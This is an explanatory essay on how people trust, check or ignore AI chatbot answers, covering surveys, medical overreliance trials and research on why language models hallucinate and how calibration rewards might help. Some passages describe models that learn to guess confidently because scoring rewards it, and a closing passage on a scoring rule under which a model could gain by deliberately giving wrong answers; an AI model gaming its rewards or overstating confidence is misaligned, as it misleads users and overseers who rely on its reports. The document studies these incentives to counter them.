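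The student figures also show that some students use AI output unchecked without trusting it. Of every 100 students, 47 did not say they trusted AI, 8 never used it in their studies, and about 70 had used its output without evaluating it. Even if all 8 non-users were among the 47, the other 39 must have used AI. Only 22 of the 92 users had never used its output unevaluated, so at least 17 of the 39, or about one student in six overall, must have done so. Some of these students may have been ambivalent rather than firmly distrustful, and some may have used unevaluated output only rarely.

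### What people mean when they say they distrust AI

People can be wary of AI without doubting its answers. Gillespie and colleagues asked people how willing they were to trust AI, both by relying on its output and by sharing information with it. Overall, 46% were willing, 35% were unwilling, and 19% were neither. For generative AI tools, 44% were willing.

When asked about particular qualities, 65% of people believed AI systems could provide accurate, reliable output and a helpful service, but only 52% believed the systems were safe, secure and ethically sound. Someone worried about privacy might refuse to give a chatbot their medical history but still believe what it says about a drug's side effects. That person would count as distrustful in the survey, but their distrust would give them no reason to check the chatbot's answer.

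Trust has fallen while use has risen. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in late 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that employees' use of AI at work rose from 54% to 67% over the same period. The researchers think that experience has made people more realistic about what AI can do. That is plausible, but the survey didn't measure how reliable the systems were. The first round also took place just before ChatGPT's release, so many people were probably judging different kinds of AI in the two rounds.

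Surveys of programmers show that the wording of a question about trust can matter a lot. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 46% did not trust their accuracy. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% used or planned to use tools whose accuracy they distrusted. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 33% trusted the tools' accuracy and 3% trusted it highly.

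In 2026, the company announced that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% the year before. The survey had changed its question, though. In 2025, it asked whether people trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools. In 2026, it asked how much they trusted the output in their work, and Stack Overflow (2026) received these answers from 14,304 people:

- 48.0% trusted it when they could easily verify it.
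- 16.3% trusted it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions.
- 16.3% trusted it for low-risk work tasks only.
- 12.3% did not trust it for most work tasks.
- 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important work decisions.
- 0.5% were not sure or did not use AI tools.

The 87% is the total of all answers that expressed any trust. A programmer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without having changed their mind. Trust may well have risen, since the models improved during the year and programmers used them more, but these two percentages can't show by how much. The 2025 figure is also unclear, because Stack Overflow has given the share who trust AI as 33%, 31% and 29% in different places.

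The most popular answer in 2026 also doesn't show that people check what chatbots tell them. A programmer may trust a piece of code because a test would quickly reveal any fault, and then never run the test. 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources, but someone can value a citation without opening the source.

These surveys have weaknesses besides their wording. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample and that frequent visitors to its site are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells its archive of human-written answers as a way to make AI more trustworthy.

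### Why people leave some answers unchecked

People may leave an answer unchecked because little depends on it. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant tasks and saw no need to check. Respondents were more careful when a client or colleague would see the result, and one explained, "I am responsible for the results." A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' participants also adjusted their checking to the likely consequences of an error.

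Programmers seem to take similar precautions when deciding what to give AI. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of those who developed with AI mainly used it to generate code in areas they knew well, while 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Programmers are more likely to notice mistakes in familiar areas, and a mistake in a draft usually does less damage than one in a system customers are using.

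Checking answers more carefully when the stakes are higher is sensible because a person can usually judge how much an answer matters before reading it. This works even if the answer shows no sign of error, but it requires judging the stakes accurately. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants skipped checks on simple facts and general knowledge, but a simple fact such as a filing deadline can matter a great deal.

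Other people skip the check because it takes time. Many use a chatbot to work faster, and one of Kelley and colleagues' respondents called checking "an extra step". Checking can take programmers a long time. ADTmag reports that in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 66% complained of AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Code that is nearly right is slow to check because the programmer has to read all of it to find the error.

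Pressure at work may make people less willing to check AI answers. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees under more strain reported more complacent use of AI, with a correlation of 0.31. This leaves most of the variation unexplained and doesn't establish that the strain came first. Having to correct mistakes from unchecked AI output may also add to employees' strain. Kelley and colleagues point to similar evidence in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey of knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues. Those workers described checking AI's claims against its cited sources or independent ones, but said that lack of time limited their ability to think critically.

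Even people with time to check need some way to choose which answers to check. Distrusting chatbots in general doesn't help them choose, and neither does trusting every answer 80%. If checking every answer would take longer than doing the work without the chatbot, a person may check none and still distrust the chatbot as much as before.

Many people therefore wait until something looks wrong before checking an answer. In 11% of the replies to Kelley and colleagues, people said they check when a result seems suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they do the same, and one said, "I follow my gut instinct." This can save time when an error is obvious. But Kelley and colleagues warn that it may lead people to skip verification when the only errors are hard to spot, and a chatbot's fluent style makes that more likely.

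Ryser and colleagues are more favourable to intuition. They recommend it as a quick test of plausibility, especially when a person has no practical way to verify an answer, though they acknowledge that it can create unwarranted confidence. Intuition takes little effort and may catch some errors by prompting people to look more closely. It is much less useful for deciding that an answer doesn't need checking, because an invented court case can seem as plausible as a real one to someone who doesn't know the law. People who rely on suspicion may also overestimate how well it works, since they remember the errors it caught and don't know about the ones it missed.

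One participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey described a more careful rule. They were more likely to verify an answer if an error would have a large impact, if they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. The first two conditions would prompt a check even when the answer looked sound.

Checks also vary in quality. About a quarter of the replies to Kelley and colleagues mentioned comparing the answer with other sources. People mostly used search engines and websites, sometimes including the sources the AI had listed. Some consulted human experts, and a few compared several AI tools. Some of these methods are less independent of the original answer than others. Two AI tools may repeat the same popular misconception, and a search engine may now show an AI-written overview above its links, so someone who reads only the overview is relying on another AI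 answer.

### Warnings and instructions to check

Chatbot makers often place a short notice near the answer saying that AI can make mistakes. Kelley and colleagues tested reactions to such wording by showing people hypothetical statements and asking them to highlight words they found helpful or unhelpful. In one explanation, the statement that AI "can make mistakes" received 1.4 favourable reactions for every unfavourable one, while the instruction that followed, to always check and verify AI-generated information, received 3.9.

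People therefore liked the instruction much more than this warning, although the warning also drew more favourable than unfavourable reactions. They responded worse to other statements, especially one about AI giving inconsistent results. The researchers recommend specific advice on checking instead of vague warnings repeated with every answer, since most people already know that AI makes mistakes. They add that new users may still need the reminder.

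Participants in Ryser and colleagues' study were more favourable to warnings. Asked how to reduce hallucinations, 16% suggested clear warnings about the models' uncertainty, and 20% wanted models to cite their sources consistently. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because someone can want warnings in principle and still find a particular notice unhelpful.

Neither survey tested whether any of this wording makes people check answers more. How much people like the wording is a poor guide, because Kelley and colleagues' respondents also liked statements that AI is constantly improving. Such statements may be true, but they could raise people's trust without helping them with the answer they are reading.

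Telling people to verify answers also doesn't make verification quicker. One respondent wrote that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI" and asked for quick and easy ways to do it. Others wanted to know how often AI is wrong and which subjects it handles more reliably. That information would give people a better basis for deciding what to check than a general warning does.

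## When do people follow wrong answers and reject right ones?

A language model's internal calculations contain some information about how likely an answer is to be right, but little of it reaches the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this loss by showing 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asking how likely each answer was to be right. Some people judged answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, while others judged GPT-4o mini's answers to trivia questions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

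The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it picked. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

They scored both sets of estimates on calibration error and discrimination. To calculate calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence, took the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps, with more weight on larger groups. If someone is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.30. They measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen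 wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Score | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
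| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

People who read ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were much too confident in them. With GPT-4o mini, people's calibration was nearly as good as the model's, but they were still only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the model was unsure about, so GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the experiment's trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of a wider sample. A person who knew how well the model usually did would have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the model's own confidence separated them fairly well on the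 same questions.

### Length and stated certainty

In a second experiment, the models wrote answers at three lengths and said whether they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of them. People were more confident in an answer when the model expressed more certainty and when the answer was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People's AUC on this task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies.

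Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write more confidently than their own probabilities warrant. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model also generates its explanation after its answer, so the most probable continuation may be text that supports that answer. The experiments didn't test either idea.

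Since people responded to expressions of doubt, the researchers estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's real confidence. They kept only the ratings in which it happened to match, and the last column of the table shows the results. These look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" to get good scores on the same data. For GPT-3.5, though, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

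Matched wording didn't improve people's own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants answered after seeing the model's answer, and they chose the same option 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants didn't know the subjects, so even when they recognised a doubtful answer, they had nothing better to replace it with. Someone with time to look things up could make more use of wording that signals doubt.

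In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tended to rate a model's biased output as neutral or poor, but their own answers often stayed the same or got worse after they read it.

### Confident phrases and friendly greetings

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of wording in *Rel-A.I* by hiding the AI's answers. In each of three experiments, 50 people played a trivia game. They saw a question and only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". They could rely on the hidden answer, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later, for no points. In one experiment, people relied on confident phrases 95% of the time and hesitant ones about 10% of the time.

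How much people relied on phrases in between, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", depended on context. Reliance was about five percentage points higher when the agent was otherwise hesitant than when it was otherwise confident. It was also higher for mathematics questions (58.5%) than for law questions (49.6%), perhaps because people think of computers as good at calculation. So even if a developer matches a model's phrases to its accuracy, people may read the same phrase differently in different settings.

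Friendly greetings had a much smaller effect on reliance. Opening with a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" raised people's ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% on average, but their reliance on it by only 1.7%. According to the abstract, people also relied 30% more on models they perceived as more competent. That figure compares people with different opinions of the agent, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding a greeting.

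In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested the effect of a warm tone, using complete answers that people could check. They gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each, along with answers from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, three of them right and three wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!"

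When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer (p = 0.030). The researchers emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The effect was also not significant across all answers combined (p = 0.077). If warmth does matter, it probably makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth did not measurably reduce how often people chose the right answer, so it may mostly have moved them from one wrong answer to another.

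These results fit Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' finding that people did not trust a friendlier chatbot more overall. The evidence that confident wording and answer length affect people's judgement is stronger than the evidence that warmth does.

### Answers that fit what people already believe

People may be especially likely to accept a wrong answer when it agrees with what they already think. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Elsweiler and colleagues in which people failed to check results that confirmed their beliefs. In their own experiment, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each topic, but didn't record what they believed beforehand. Those who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with a wrong answer about it and less likely to find the right one.

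Several of the wrong answers were ones a moderately informed person might expect. One question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which kills by spreading disease and doesn't eat people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat. Someone who knew that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal could easily have taken the wrong answer as confirmation. Such prior beliefs may explain the result, but familiarity is only a rough measure of them.

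### People who check and people who don't

Participants in the warmth experiment could open a web search with one click, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. There was no detectable difference in how often they visited these sites when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong.

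This doesn't match how people described their behaviour. When asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants said their checking depended on the answer or the situation. Some may have checked by questioning the chatbot or opening another AI tool, which the count of ordinary websites doesn't include. But the answers that sounded wrong to participants, and so led them to search, were apparently not especially likely to be wrong.

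People who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to visit outside sources and more likely to message the chatbot. They were also more likely to agree with its answers, both right and wrong. People who believed a question was too hard for a chatbot were much less likely to agree with either. Participants could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, since the odds that they would agree were about three times as high for right answers. But general trust or doubt about the chatbot mostly changed how often they agreed overall. The researchers measured trust after the task, so using the chatbot may also have affected it.

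Checking websites did not make people measurably more accurate. The researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict, so a quick search could easily turn up another page with the same mistake. A search would probably help more in catching an invented court case.

In Liu and colleagues' trip-planning task, people who accepted more planted errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute. Those who accepted fewer copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. When ranking survival equipment, some people who relied heavily on the chatbot returned to its list before each choice, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. People who relied on it less tended to read its answer once and then finish the ranking themselves. Several described starting with their own ideas, including one who had "a rough outline in my mind".

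These patterns are correlations. Frequent copying may let errors through, but someone who already trusts the chatbot will also copy more. The researchers gave each person one overreliance score per task and applied it to every short stretch of activity in that task, so the data don't show that a particular paste or pause led to a mistake.

Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot had little chance of discovering its errors by questioning it, because the researchers had instructed it to defend its wrong answers with plausible reasons. A chatbot without that instruction might have corrected itself or repeated the mistake.

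### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Most of these participants had no special knowledge of the questions. Doctors have more relevant knowledge, but wrong advice still affects them. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

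The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the group given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases where its advice was sound, the gap on the other three was about twice the average.

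The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so the difference in results combines the harm from errors with the loss of useful help. The trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), doesn't answer this question either, because it gave both groups wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1 to test a remedy.

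Experiments with other medical AI do show people performing worse than they would unaided. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians in nine American states made treatment decisions, and those who saw inaccurate AI predictions did significantly worse than clinicians without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a similar result among 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made them far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect support reduced their accuracy to below its starting level.

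Some of this effect may have little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the medical advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate under either label. A doctor may follow a wrong suggestion because it draws attention to a plausible diagnosis, whatever its source.

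### Rejecting right answers

People can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave difficult cases to 50 physicians. One group could use GPT-4 and conventional resources, and the other could use only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group with only conventional resources.

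Physicians dismissed some valid suggestions, but this may explain only part of the gap between their performance with AI and the model's performance alone. *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that the researchers wrote sophisticated prompts for the model, whereas physicians often asked it short questions as if it were a search engine. In some cases, physicians may never have received the answer that the model gave when it worked alone.

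Doctors using AI have done better in later trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial in which physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses. Doctors with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to separate following wrong answers from rejecting right ones. The researchers asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each, then showed them the answer and sources from CORA, a system built on the model Llama-4 Scout, and let them change their answers. All the physicians saw the same advice that the researchers scored, so prompting skill did not affect the results. The physicians' accuracy rose from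 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the assisted physicians were right in 608.

The difference of 36 comes from three groups of decisions:

- In 61, the physician started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one.
- In 6, the physician and CORA both started with the right answer, but the physician changed to a wrong one.
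- In 31, CORA was wrong and the physician kept the right answer.

The physicians therefore missed 67 of CORA's right answers and avoided 31 of its mistakes. They also switched from a right answer to a wrong one from CORA 17 times, often because they thought a cited source supported it. In this experiment, physicians lost more right answers by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice, though these counts don't reflect how serious each mistake was.

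People often call this resistance algorithm aversion, especially when someone rejects an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake. Medical Economics, a trade publication, reports that in about 75% of studies, people distrusted and overrode algorithms even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate. The tendency was strongest among highly trained experts. The 75% figure measures how often studies found aversion, not how much accuracy people lost because of it.

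People sometimes reject right answers for reasons other than an earlier mistake. A physician may see the case differently, or may not want to abandon a diagnosis they have already made. In the warmth experiment, people who got a wrong first answer from the chatbot were not detectably less likely to agree with the chatbot overall. But nobody told them which answers were wrong, so many may not have noticed the mistake.

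If people reject a model's answers at random and at a fixed rate, they reject more right answers as the model improves. Suppose someone rejects 20 out of every 100 answers. If the model is right 60% of the time, they would be expected to reject 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If it is right 95% of the time, they would be expected to reject 19 right answers and one wrong one. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians who were wrong adopted CORA's right answer 64.3% of the time. At that rate, physicians overall would have finished just under 90% correct if CORA had always been right.

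That calculation assumes people don't change their habits as models improve. They may reject fewer answers as they see fewer mistakes, or they may keep distrusting AI because they remember past ones. None of these trials followed the same people from an older model to a newer one, so they show that rejecting answers can now do a lot of harm, but not how the total harm has changed.

### Expertise, self-confidence and stakes

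People with expertise can compare an answer with what they already know. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience mattered most when the suggestion was wrong.

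Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians were generally better than laypeople at resisting an AI's errors, but deferred to it more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own opinion. Expertise may also make people more likely to reject correct answers, if algorithm aversion really is strongest among experts.

Feeling knowledgeable about a topic protects people less than actually knowing about it. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the model's answers about it. Knowledge of chatbots may help more. In the warmth experiment, participants who knew more about AI were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although they were no more likely to check. In the Pakistan trial, the problem persisted after a 20-hour training course, but the trial had no untrained group,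 so it can't show whether the course reduced the problem.

In the warmth experiment, unlike familiarity with the topic, participants' confidence in their own answers was associated with agreeing less often with wrong answers and finding the right ones more often. But they rated their confidence after answering, when some had already consulted other sources. Confidence may have helped them resist the chatbot, or it may have reflected the good evidence they had found.

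The effect of stakes is harder to judge, because none of these experiments varied how serious the consequences were for the same task. In the trivia game, participants knew that their scores wouldn't affect their pay. Doctors worked on questions or written cases, where a mistake could not hurt a patient. The surveys suggest that people check more when an answer matters, but these experiments can't confirm it.

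In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with AI advice available. They replaced a right judgement with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate was similar with and without time pressure, but their errors were larger under pressure.

### Planted errors and errors at work

Researchers plant errors so that they have enough to study, but this can greatly exaggerate how often people meet bad advice. The trial in Pakistan put errors in half the cases for one group, and the warmth experiment made half the chatbot's answers wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI for examining lung tissue in which only 120 of 5,264 displayed predictions (2.3%) were wrong. These appear to have been the model's own mistakes, not planted ones.

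Pathologists' diagnoses matched the AI's wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 cases (78%), but only 12 of the 93 had changed from right to wrong. In the other 81, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so 78% probably overstates the rate of overreliance. Many of the same cases seem to have been hard for both the AI and the pathologists.

Chanda and colleagues' data show the same overlap. Physicians working alone were right in 73% of the decisions where CORA was right, but only 52% of those where it was wrong. Researchers can plant an error in an easy case that the doctor would otherwise have got right, so experiments with planted errors may overstate how many correct decisions a typical AI mistake would turn into wrong ones.

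People gave up right answers fairly often when a real AI wrongly contradicted them. The physicians switched to a wrong answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they started right and CORA was wrong. In the lung trial, the counts imply that the pathologists changed at least 31% of their right diagnoses to match the AI when its prediction was wrong. There were few such changes mainly because the AI was seldom wrong and the pathologists had often been wrong on the same cases.

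Experiments could also understate how readily people accept an error. Someone who sees a wrong answer to every other question has more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one a month. People may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching. The warmth experiment excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. This was a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it may also have removed some of the most trusting users.

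As models have improved, researchers have found it harder to avoid planting plausible errors. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier models had answered badly, but current models could answer most of them. They had to write five of their six questions themselves, looking for details that online sources confuse. The errors that models still make may therefore be harder for users to notice than the ones that first taught them to be cautious.

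## Can a model be trained to say when it is unsure?

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did. A developer could use those probabilities to train a model to state its confidence, or to abstain when it is low.

Models can be trained to do this to some degree. One training method made a small model's stated confidence nearly match its accuracy on the kind of question used in training, and two Google models from autumn 2026 seldom guess when they lack a fact. But much of the usual training and testing of models rewards guessing.

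### Why models learn to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both stages of a model's training. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to imitate its training text. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If the text never mentions a person's birthday, the model has learned only what a statement about a birthday looks like, and any date fits equally well. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities match its training text will get some of these facts wrong even if the text contains no errors. They also show that the error rate should be at least about the share of such facts that appear only once in the text, which is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once,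 the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Some theorists think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could look up a fixed set of facts, do simple sums and say "I don't know" to everything else. This program would presumably still fail Xu and colleagues' standard, because "I don't know" isn't the right answer, but it would never state a falsehood.

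In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the model from an imitator of text into an assistant. They judge the result largely by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score slightly above zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

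Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Training often uses the same scoring. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training process makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers usually train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as real knowledge. Training on people's preferences can make this worse. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can get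 a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

This explains why guessing improves benchmark scores, but Kalai and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained under different rules would guess less. Under their argument, a developer could still train a model to abstain and accept lower scores.

### Making "I don't know" worth saying

Kalai and colleagues propose that each benchmark question should state how confident the model must be before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence.

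If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is zero when p equals t. The model therefore does better to answer when p is above the threshold t and to abstain when p is below it.

Take t = 0.75. The penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At lower thresholds it should answer:

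| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score with a 60% chance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers. Hallucination researchers have also used such penalties, but mostly in separate tests and without telling the model how many points a mistake would lose. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because one more hallucination test would change little while most other scores still favour guessing. They also want the instructions to state the penalty. If it is unstated, small penalties favour models that guess more and large ones favour models that abstain more. Stating it lets a single model do best at every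 threshold by changing when it abstains.

Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would match the harm it could do, but that harm varies by user and task. Kalai and colleagues settle for thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary but known in advance.

### Getting a measure of confidence from a model

A threshold is useful only if the model has an estimate of its chance of being right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Researchers can extract this estimate in several ways, all of which can fail.

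The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, which Steyvers and colleagues used, are easiest to interpret when the answer is just the letter of a multiple-choice option. A chart from OpenAI that Kalai and colleagues reprint shows that GPT-4's probabilities for these letters closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

In longer answers, the probability depends on the wording as well as the claim. For example, a model may split the probability of one date between "30 September" and "September 30". The probability is also harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering, because the model has typically settled on an answer by the time it writes it out. It then gives the answer's tokens a probability close to 1, whether or not the answer is right.

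Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person, it is probably guessing. But a model can also repeat a mistake. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, instead of separate letters, so asking again doesn't remove the cause of the error. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Repeated sampling also costs more because the model has to generate several answers.

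The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Without special training, that number can be worthless. Damani and colleagues tested a model trained with the usual right-or-wrong reward. It answered 63% of questions correctly, but its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50. A model would get the same scores by claiming 100% confidence in every answer.

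### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, changed the reward so that an accurate number pays. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It works like this for each practice question:

1. The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1.
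2. A program compares the answer with the correct one and awards 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0.
4. The training process makes outputs that earned a higher total more likely in future.

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer earns −q². Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right:

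| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Stating the accurate number, 60%, gives the highest expected reward. In general, a model that states its true chance p of being right can expect a reward of p². Because this reward rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

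A model gains nothing by writing deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Such answers carry no penalty, but they also score zero, which is never better than p². This depends on the choice of penalty, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The familiar logarithmic penalty also favours accurate confidence, but it has no upper limit. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence, its expected logarithmic penalty is about 0.67, more than the 0.6 points it can expect for correctness. It would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

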